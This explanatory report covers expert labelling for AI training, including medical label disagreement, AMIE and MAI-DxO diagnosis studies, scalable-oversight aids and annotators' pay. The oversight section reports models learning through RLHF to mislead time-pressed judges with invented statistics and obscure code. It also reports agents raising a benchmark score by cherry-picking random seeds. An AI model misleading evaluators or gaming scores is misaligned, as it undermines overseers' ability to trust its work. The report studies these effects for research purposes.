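For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (2021), Freeman, Hammel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked on medical imaging at Google Health. Every team had trouble with experts disagreeing about how to label the same image. One team had clinicians use photographs of the retina to rate the risk of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on a four-point scale. The clinicians all agreed on some photographs, but one photograph received all four ratings.

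Some of this disagreement came from the task itself. The experts had to judge glaucoma from a photograph alone, which nobody had trained them to do. In a clinic, they would also know the patient's age, family history and eye pressure. They had also trained in different places, and some were quicker than others to flag a possible case. On a pathology project, half the annotators interpreted a question differently from the other half, which made at least half of the data useless.

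Clear written criteria don't remove the problem, because doctors also disagree about how to apply them. A developer still needs one label per image, and the method of combining opinions can change it. In this invented example, five doctors rate a photograph 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the highest risk, and the clinic refers anyone rated 3 or above to a specialist:

| Method | Result | Refer the patient? |
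|---|---|---|
| Most common rating | 2 | No |
| Average rating | 2.4 | No |
| Refer if at least two doctors would | Two would | Yes |
| Discussion, in which one doctor points out a small bleed the others missed | 4 | Yes |
| Later tests of the patient's vision | Glaucoma | Yes |

Voting corrects random mistakes but works badly when only one doctor has noticed the sign that matters. The doctors can still reach the right answer by discussing the case, which researchers call adjudication. But adjudication takes more expert time, and a confident doctor who is wrong can persuade the others.

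A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of tissue, is usually much better evidence than either. But doctors only biopsy patients they already suspect of having the disease. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a certain cancer. Doctors biopsy 100 people and find 40 of the cancers, so the records count the other ten patients with cancer as healthy. A model that flags exactly the 50 patients with cancer will appear to have raised ten false alarms, while a model that flags only the 40 the doctors found will get a perfect score. Training on these labels would teach a model to overlook the cancers that doctors overlook. Following the patients would correct most of the ten labels, but it would take several years.

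### Sharing the work on medical images

A model that reads scans may need tens of thousands of labelled examples, too many for a few specialists to mark alone. *A Radiologist's Perspective of Medical Annotations for AI Programs* describes how specialists can share the work with less qualified people.

A radiologist first decides what to mark. For a model that finds bleeding in the brain, this includes calcium deposits that look like blood, so that the model can learn the difference. The radiologist then chooses how to mark each structure. Drawing a box, for example, is much quicker than tracing an outline. After a trial on a small set of images, the radiologist writes an illustrated manual and trains specialists at an outside vendor, who train the general annotators. Annotation software can speed up tracing by interpolating between marked images, but someone has to check the results. A qualified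 doctor gives the final sign-off, which US Food and Drug Administration standards require, according to the article.

Non-specialists can do only part of this work. The article recommends using the relevant specialists where possible, because general annotators and even doctors from other fields find it difficult, and correcting a bad label takes longer than making a good one.

Instructions matter for specialists too. A radiology specialist told Freeman and colleagues that, to miss as few cases as possible, it is better to ask annotators "Can [condition] be ruled out?" than to ask how confident they are that the condition may be present. Developers add extra images of rare diseases to their collections, and annotators who notice that they are finding far more disease than usual may become reluctant to report it. One manual therefore included an instruction to imagine a screening clinic in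 a region where the condition was common. The teams tried out their instructions on a few trusted experts, then tested new annotators before giving them large numbers of images.

Hospitals keep a radiologist's written report with most scans, and a language model can avoid some of this work by turning the report into a list of findings without anyone looking at the image again. The model has to distinguish "no sign of pneumonia" from "pneumonia cannot be excluded", and to recognise when a finding is old. Omissions are harder to handle. A radiologist looking for a broken rib may not mention a harmless scar on the lung, so a missing finding doesn't prove that the scan was clear. Even a model that reads the reports perfectly will also copy any mistakes in them. A developer therefore needs to check both whether the model understood the reports and whether the reports match the scans, and the second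 check requires radiologists.

### HealthBench: criteria for whole conversations

OpenAI's HealthBench, which several of the rubric experiments used, covers the parts of a consultation beyond the diagnosis. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations on seven themes, including a harder subset of 1,000. The doctors' criteria cover five aspects of quality.

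The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their average. They were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for information the user had left out. These were 2025 models, and current ones are probably better. The gap still shows that doctors' time is better spent annotating the kinds of conversation where a model sometimes fails badly than those where it is consistently good.

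When a model applies these criteria, disagreement among doctors limits how often its verdicts can match theirs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that doctors agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time. If doctors are equally accurate and their errors are independent, 75% agreement means each doctor is right about 85% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75), and 55% agreement means about 66%. Even a perfect grader would then agree with an individual doctor on only about 66% to 85% of the criteria.

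### AMIE: inventing patients with a known diagnosis

Scoring consultations is easier than producing enough of them to train a model. Google licensed transcripts of 98,919 real medical visits to train AMIE, but the transcripts covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit and were full of interruptions, slang and unfinished sentences. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had AMIE write more consultations itself, which is the main example in medicine of automating the writing that annotators do.

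The researchers started with a list of diseases. For each disease, a program collected 60 passages from the web about its symptoms, its treatment and the people who get it, and another model removed the irrelevant ones. AMIE used the rest to invent a patient. It then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who determined when the conversation was over. A fourth copy, which was given the correct diagnosis, acted as a critic and gave the doctor feedback on how to improve. The doctor then interviewed the same patient again from the beginning. The researchers repeated this twice, discarded consultations in which the doctor failed to reach an accurate diagnosis, and trained AMIE on the rest. The improved AMIE then produced the next set of consultations.

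Researchers who choose the disease before simulating a consultation know the correct diagnosis. *Self-Instruct* also generated the label before the input for classification tasks. Each round of simulation produced 11,686 consultations on 5,230 conditions. If a doctor and an actor had role-played them at 20 minutes per consultation, each would have needed almost 3,900 hours.

Experts wrote comparatively little of the training data. They supplied step-by-step reasoning for 191 exam questions, long answers to 64 health questions and 65 summaries of medical notes. They also decided which qualities the critic should look for, such as empathy and professionalism. Tu and colleagues say that how well they could describe a good conversation in the critic's instructions limited how much the dialogues could improve.

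The simulated patients are also a weakness. They did not cover the full range of people's backgrounds and personalities, and AMIE did worse with those who had low English literacy. The simulated patient and doctor can also share an error. If AMIE is wrong about how a disease usually starts, the patient will describe the wrong early symptoms, the doctor will recognise the disease from them, and the filter will keep the consultation because the diagnosis counts as correct.

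Tu and colleagues compared the trained model, AMIE, with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and had a text chat with both AMIE and a doctor, without knowing which was which. Three specialists rated each pair of consultations. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and it scored higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors' 26. When the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as when it had asked the questions itself. Its advantage in diagnosis therefore seems to have come from interpreting the answers rather than asking better questions.

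The format favoured AMIE, since doctors rarely diagnose people by text chat and AMIE's longer replies may have looked more caring. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, August 2026) reports that Google has since tested AMIE in simulated video consultations. The study was also limited because only ten of its 159 scenarios were mainly about patients with no worrying new diagnosis, while doctors in primary care spend most of their time ruling disease out.

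### When the model influences its own gold label

The study at the Boston clinic used real patients and a different version of AMIE, which ran on Gemini 2.5, a general model, with no medical fine-tuning. The researchers refined its instructions using doctors' feedback and conversations with simulated patients. A stronger general model had apparently made the large set of training dialogues unnecessary for this task, though the simulated patients were still useful for testing.

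Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and at the top in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know which diagnoses came from AMIE and which from doctors found no significant difference in quality. The study appeared in The Lancet in October, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

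AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnoses behind these accuracy figures, and reading the records more carefully can't correct for that. The clinic's doctors received AMIE's transcript and suggested diagnoses before they saw the patient. Doctors completed 60 surveys and reported in only 16 that they hadn't had a chance to read this material. The three internists who set the final diagnosis didn't see AMIE's output, but they relied on records written by doctors who often had. If a doctor accepted AMIE's suggestion and ordered no test, the suggestion could become the gold label, and AMIE would be scored as correct for matching it.

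AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the 52 cases without a confirming test. This kind of influence would produce such a difference, but those cases may also have been easier. Brodeur and colleagues' more convincing result is that accuracy remained high in the 46 cases with a confirming test.

### Microsoft's simulated hospital

Microsoft addressed the lack of known correct diagnoses by using cases that doctors had already solved. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a simulation. The player, a doctor or a model, reads a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it.

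At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a test wasn't in the published case. Players could tell from this that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. The doctors had to check only a sample, and the gatekeeper could supply results for any test a player requested.

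Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis with a test, for $795.

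A model also judged the final diagnoses, using a five-point scale written by doctors. It counted a diagnosis as correct if any difference from the published one would hardly change the patient's care. Doctors graded 112 of these diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, usually because it had been too strict. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for those made by people. Comparing a diagnosis with a known answer is evidently much easier than deciding whether a long reply meets HealthBench's criteria.

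The final study appeared in Science in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate on the very hard journal cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was 80% accurate, compared with 47% for the doctors. Without references, doctors got 22% of the hard cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

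Microsoft built both the system and the test, which compares the system with individual doctors. The 21 doctors in the 2025 version were all generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. None of the journal cases involved a healthy patient, so they don't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that isn't there. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, and MAI-DxO's lead on them was smaller, at 33 points instead of 47. That is still a large lead, and it would be hard to argue from these results that a generalist's unaided diagnosis should be the standard for judging MAI-DxO.

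Simulations don't show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose clinic tried AMIE. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system will assess patients in emergency waiting rooms. Researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. This should avoid the circular labels of the AMIE study if the doctors don't see the system's output first.

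### What a doctor's label adds

Microsoft's figures for the hard cases give a rough idea of what happens when a doctor checks a more accurate model. If their errors were independent, 100 cases would divide like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 30 | 53 |
| Model wrong | 6 | 11 |

A developer who used the doctor's diagnosis as the gold label would mark 53 correct answers as mistakes. A doctor who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would fix six errors and create 53. In practice the doctor would probably fix fewer, since cases the model gets wrong are likely to be difficult for doctors too.

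The six cases are still worth finding. If a disagreement leads to another test or a specialist's opinion, the doctor's label helps to catch errors that the model would have missed, even though the doctor is usually wrong. The doctor and the model also agree on the right answer in 30 cases, which a developer could check less thoroughly. A quick opinion loses its value as the final answer, but biopsies and records of what later happened to the patient are still valuable, and doctors have to produce most of them. Doctors also supplied the answers to Microsoft's hard cases, but they had the full results and had published their conclusions.

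Choosing a treatment is a different kind of question, because the right choice depends on what the patient wants to avoid. If p is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when:

p × (benefit if the patient is ill) > (1 − p) × (harm if the patient is well)

Two patients with the same 20% chance of a disease can need different decisions about treatment. Suppose the first thinks missing the disease would be nine times as bad as being treated unnecessarily. The expected harm is then 1.8 from waiting (0.2 × 9) and 0.8 from treating (0.8 × 1), so treatment makes sense. The second dreads the side effects and puts the ratio at three to one, which lowers the expected harm of waiting to 0.6, so waiting makes sense. A single gold label of "treat" would be wrong for the second patient, however accurate the diagnosis. An annotator can judge whether a model explained the options and asked about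 the patient's priorities, but can't supply those priorities.

The quality of a treatment plan also depends on local practice. In the Boston clinic, evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the doctors' in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. The doctors worked there and had seen the patients, while AMIE had only the chat. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a test of how a later version of AMIE managed treatment over several visits, using 100 scenarios based on British clinical guidance. A plan that scores well on such a test might be unsuitable in a country where the recommended drug is unavailable or a scan takes months to arrange. Annotators who know the local health system can spot such problems even if they are worse at diagnosis.

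Doctors are needed partly because someone has to be responsible. A doctor's signature on a set of labels gives a regulator someone to question about them, though it doesn't make the labels more accurate. During every AMIE conversation at the clinic, a doctor watched the screen and could stop the chat if the patient was at risk. No doctor had to stop a chat, but doctors did speak up in three cases, twice to clarify symptoms or when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had told a patient that a past operation was still to come.

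## Helping annotators judge work beyond their own ability

Annotators may have to judge work that they couldn't have produced. For example, a programmer might review code that uses an unfamiliar library, or a generalist might decide which of two medical answers is better. Because training rewards whatever the annotator approves, a model can gain approval by making its wrong answers more convincing as well as by being right more often.

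Suppose annotators approve 90% of a model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. They approve 65% of its answers overall (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4). If the model becomes right 60% of the time, approval rises to 70%. But approval also rises to 70% if the model is still right half the time but its wrong answers fool annotators 50% of the time instead of 40%. Both changes raise the model's reward by the same amount, so reinforcement learning strengthens both equally.

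Developers have tried to help annotators by showing them critiques written by models and debates between models. They have also looked for ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker judge.

### Answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, hired through Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases.

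For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong (before → after) | Wrong answers that judges approved (before → after) |
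|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, general reward model | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but judges' approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. With the specific reward model, the judges were less accurate than chance. They still used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer than before on programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests judges tried.

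This evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people is weaker than it looks, because part of the experiment had a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and reports that it cut the passages to a few hundred tokens during training. In more than 85% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models never saw the passage at all, so they had no way to recognise a right answer.

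Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model but cut the passages as before, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human judgments or rerun the other two versions. They did find that the programming experiment had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people.

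The original study is still good evidence that persuasive errors fool people who are short of time, but much weaker evidence of how often normal training produces such errors. A developer can also address part of the problem in a way that costs less than hiring better judges, by making sure that the model and the reward model both have the material needed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

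### Critiques that point out faults

A fault is often easier to confirm than to find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this by asking annotators to list everything wrong with summaries of long texts. For each summary, some annotators also saw up to eight criticisms from a model. These annotators found about 50% more faults than the others and took only slightly longer.

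More criticisms could just mean more bad ones, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Annotators found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The person who planted the flaw judged 71% of the aided annotators' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unaided ones. The model's criticisms were less helpful on average than people's own, but they still improved the results because annotators could use the good ones and ignore the rest.

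OpenAI applied the idea to code from ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. Because the bugs were planted, contractors knew what a good critique should mention, and they agreed with each other more than when they ranked critiques of unaltered code.

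CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. Better reviewers might have done well against CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

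Planted bugs are more severe and harder to spot than the ones ChatGPT's annotators usually catch. On bugs that annotators had already caught in ordinary work, CriticGPT's lead was smaller:

| Critique compared with an unaided person's | How often contractors preferred it |
|---|---|
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% (58.0–62.8%) |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% (60.5–65.1%) |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced the 60% result and said that the company was starting to add such critics to its labelling work. But CriticGPT alone did at least as well as a person working with it. The ranges overlap, so adding a person didn't clearly make the critiques better or worse. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented or trivial faults, though still more than unaided people did. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their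 own.

Deleting the right comments takes skill. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a bug, and a critic reports a bug in 16 of these and in 24 of the 80 sound programs. The annotator's labels then depend on which reports they accept:

| What the annotator does | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Approves every program without using the critic | 20 |
| Accepts every report | 28 |
| Accepts half of the reports at random | 24 |
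| Accepts all the real reports and a quarter of the false ones | 10 |

An annotator who can't tell a real bug from an invented one makes more mistakes using the critic than by approving everything, although approving everything would teach the model nothing.

Critiques also failed to help in the experiment closest to their intended use. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs this hard to tell apart, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each, and it missed the bugs too.

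Newer models are much better at finding faults, and experts now use them for this, as mathematicians did when scoring proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2. But a person who relies on a model's investigation can miss what the model missed. This may be why OpenAI's agent-assisted audit of SWE-Bench Pro found fewer faulty tasks than its engineers did.

### Debates between models

A single critic can mislead an annotator, but a second model arguing the other side can point out its mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates on questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. Judges saw the question, both answers and the arguments, but not the story. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges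 to trust only those.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly:

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, model judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. A more persuasive single adviser made the judges less accurate. An ordinary chatbot is more like the single adviser, since it gives one answer and nobody argues the other side.

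Hiding the story from the judges made the test favourable to debate, because they lacked only information, which a verified quotation could supply. They could understand the quotation as well as the debaters could. But quoting a physics derivation doesn't explain it to an annotator who can't follow it. Each question also had one right answer, which one of the debaters always defended, whereas a chatbot's two replies may both be wrong.

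If two debaters argued for 0.81 and 0.846 as the answer to the earlier question about entangled qubits, a generalist couldn't settle the debate by reading quotations, but could run a simulation if a physicist had written one. Khan and colleagues expect debates in mathematics to need simulators and those in physics to need experimental data. Without evidence the judge can check, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct.

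An earlier study with the same kind of hidden text had found no benefit when models did the debating, so the result depends on how good the debaters are. When human judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations. Stronger models may therefore help. Letting the judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

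The judges' confidence also helped predict which answers were correct. When Khan and colleagues kept only answers given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%. Out of every 100 questions, a developer could accept the 65 confident labels, of which about four would be wrong, and send the other 35 questions to someone who had read the story.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

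Critiques and debates try to improve the annotator's label. Weak-to-strong training instead accepts flawed labels and tries to get a strong model to learn the right lesson from them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the annotator. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The share of the performance gap recovered is:

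(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, its student is 75% accurate, and the same strong model trained on correct labels is 80% accurate, the student has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, for a score of 0.75. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would score 0.

A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining. The labels only have to show which of its existing abilities the developer wants it to use. As with a reward model, the teacher's random mistakes do less harm than its consistent ones, which the student may copy.

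When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by reinforcing the student's confident predictions during training, even when the teacher disagreed. But on the preference labels used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on these labels first rose and then fell during training, as it began to copy the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theory, tracing the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warns against training for too long.

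Claude agents have since done much better on preference labels, at least with small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which a Qwen model with half a billion weights taught one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

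The agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked, and a program scored each one against the correct labels, so the labels guided the search even though the agents never saw them. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest. The best method did work on separate mathematics and coding data, so the improvement wasn't all luck. But when the team tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training data, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been chance.

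All these experiments also used models as the weak teachers, and people may make different mistakes. Burns and colleagues add that their strong models were pretrained on a great deal of expert human writing, which may have made good answers unusually easy to draw out. Many current annotation jobs have the same advantage, since the model has also been trained on medical and legal textbooks, but it helps less when the skill is new to people as well.

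### How much expertise the annotator still needs

Amplify Partners hopes that critiques and debates will help amateur annotators perform like experts. The firm compares this to a blind wine tasting, in which an amateur is more likely to pick the better wine after reading the critic Robert Parker's notes. But the taster adds something only by noticing when Parker is wrong. If the taster simply follows him, the label is Parker's opinion, which a developer could have used without hiring a taster.

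Whether a less specialised annotator can check a critic's objection depends on the fault. In the earlier black hole example, a critic might object that the derivation uses a formula for kinetic energy that doesn't apply to light. Someone who has taken an undergraduate physics course could confirm this in a textbook. But if the critic objects that an approximation breaks down in a particular material, perhaps only a physicist who works on such materials could tell whether the objection is right. Aids therefore seem more likely to let a competent graduate do some of a specialist's checking than to help a generalist with work they can't follow.

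These aids can also make less specialised annotators unnecessary. The people who worked with CriticGPT mainly removed nonexistent faults from its critiques, and DeepSeek later trained a second model to do a similar job for proofs. On Microsoft's hard medical cases, the model was far more accurate than the doctors, so a doctor with the power to overrule it could easily have made the results worse.

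Specialists are harder to replace because someone has to test whether an aid works. Khan and colleagues relied on people who had read the stories without a time limit, and McAleese and colleagues relied on contractors who planted bugs. Similarly, a physicist could change one sign in a correct derivation and count how many aided annotators notice. The physicist would also need to include natural mistakes, because CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

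## Who the expert annotators are and how they work

Expert annotators include professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who annotate in addition to a full-time job, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). They come from many fields besides science, law and medicine. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) lists recent openings at Mercor for a physicist specialising in general relativity, a doctor who knows primary care in Rwanda, and a voice actor who can play a customer service agent in fluent Hebrew.

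Vendors don't draw a sharp line between experts and generalists. In the Wired essay *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), the television writer Ruth Fowler writes that an "expert" usually has a higher degree and a lot of experience in the field. Within a few months, Fowler worked as a generalist at $52 an hour and as an expert at $70. Generalist work remains common. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

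### Interviews with an AI

For a 2026 feature in The Verge, Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. One of them, whom he calls Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of it. Mercor invited her to apply, and an AI named Melvin interviewed her on camera, asking specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job if she agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She has since applied for dozens of projects and been given three, which Dzieza found was not unusual.

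AI interviews cost vendors very little, so vendors have no reason to limit how many they hold. Applicants put in most of the time. Fowler filled in ten applications and spent 20 unpaid hours on tests before getting a first contract. Vendors end up with a large pool of approved applicants they can call on as soon as a customer places an order.

### From prompt to review

On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote questions that someone might ask a chatbot, with an ideal answer and a detailed rubric for each. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Some projects also have annotators write out every step to the answer, as if they were a chatbot thinking to itself, so that the model can imitate the reasoning.

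Customers sometimes want only questions that their model gets wrong, and these become harder to write as the model improves. One linguist used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 he could manage one at best, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. The project soon ended, and five months later he still hadn't found another.

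The biggest tasks need a whole team. Mercor has groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants play the staff of an invented company, with their own email accounts and calendars. They write a hundred or more documents about a project, such as a mining company's plan to move into data centres. One worker described doing this for several 16-hour days. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails, along with the answers and rubrics.

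### Hours, monitoring and secrecy

Work usually comes in bursts. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On her second, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and people dropped whatever they were doing to claim some before none were left.

Dzieza traces much of this to the way developers buy data. For example, when a developer finds its model is weak at chemistry, a vendor hires chemists. They produce a batch of tasks, then wait while the developer finds out whether training on it helped. The developer may then want only organic chemistry, or a different kind of task, or nothing more. Vendors themselves often get little notice of these changes, so they keep more people than they need without promising them work. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time as customers' needs change, and that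 many of the complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

Mercor's contractors run a program called Insightful, which tracks what they do on their computers, and they can lose pay for time it classes as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and stop people from having AI do the work. But the records can be misleading. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris switched Insightful off while he read instructions, and worked for free when he went over the target time, because he was afraid of losing the job. His tasks looked quicker than they were. If managers use such records to set the next target, workers who log all their time will find it even harder to meet.

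Contractors usually know the customer only as "the client", and their agreements forbid them to describe the work except in very general terms. This secrecy protects developers' plans but also stops annotators from proving their experience to other vendors. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that the secrecy helps AI companies keep pay down.

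### Advertised pay and actual earnings

Most published pay figures are advertised rates. The table combines Fowler's observations with figures from PYMNTS and Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which both summarise Bloomberg's reporting.

| Date | Work | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Mercor's contract roles, including medical secretaries and film directors | $20 to $185 | Slashdot |
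| November 2025 | Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, for Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | Slashdot |
| Early 2026 | Experts on several platforms | Often $50 | Fowler |
| Early 2026 | Entry-level annotators on several platforms | As low as $16 | Fowler |
| October 2026 | Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| October 2026 | Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| October 2026 | Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |

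Earnings depend on how many hours of work are available. Mercor pays more than 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day, according to a July 2026 New York Times report cited by Human Resources Director. That averages about $133 per person per day. Mercor gives its average hourly rate as $105, so if both figures are right, the average contractor gets paid for about an hour and a quarter a day. Many contractors may not want more hours, but this is not enough for people who depend on the work.

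Fowler's first contract was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week, which would have paid about $9,000. It ended after two weeks of 10 hours each and paid about $1,040. Counting the 20 unpaid hours of tests, Fowler made $26 an hour instead of $52. On the next project, which paid $70 an hour, Fowler expected to make $500 to $1,000 a week but had earned $180 in total by the start of December.

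Some people do much better, including a playwright Dzieza spoke to who was making $10,000 a month. But nearly every Mercor worker he interviewed said that as projects went on, pay fell, demands grew and the time allowed per task shrank. Katya's third project was like her first, except that she also had to write questions the model would fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

### Cuts to generalist teams

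Several companies cut annotators in 2025, for different reasons, while demand for experts was growing. In September, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off about 500 generalists. Business Insider reported that xAI told them it was prioritizing specialists. The company did not say in its message that a model had taken over the generalists' work.

Scale AI had laid off about 200 employees in July and stopped working with about 500 contractors, but the two explanations for these cuts don't depend on automation. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly, and some large customers had pulled back after their competitor Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale.

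Google's case involves automation more directly. GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi, supplies people who rate answers from Google's Gemini models. One rater at first had 30 minutes to read, check and rate about 500 words, and later had 15, according to Guardian reporting cited by Human Resources Director. In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Internal documents seen by Wired suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system that would rate answers automatically. This suggests a plan to replace the raters, but not that the plan caused the layoffs.

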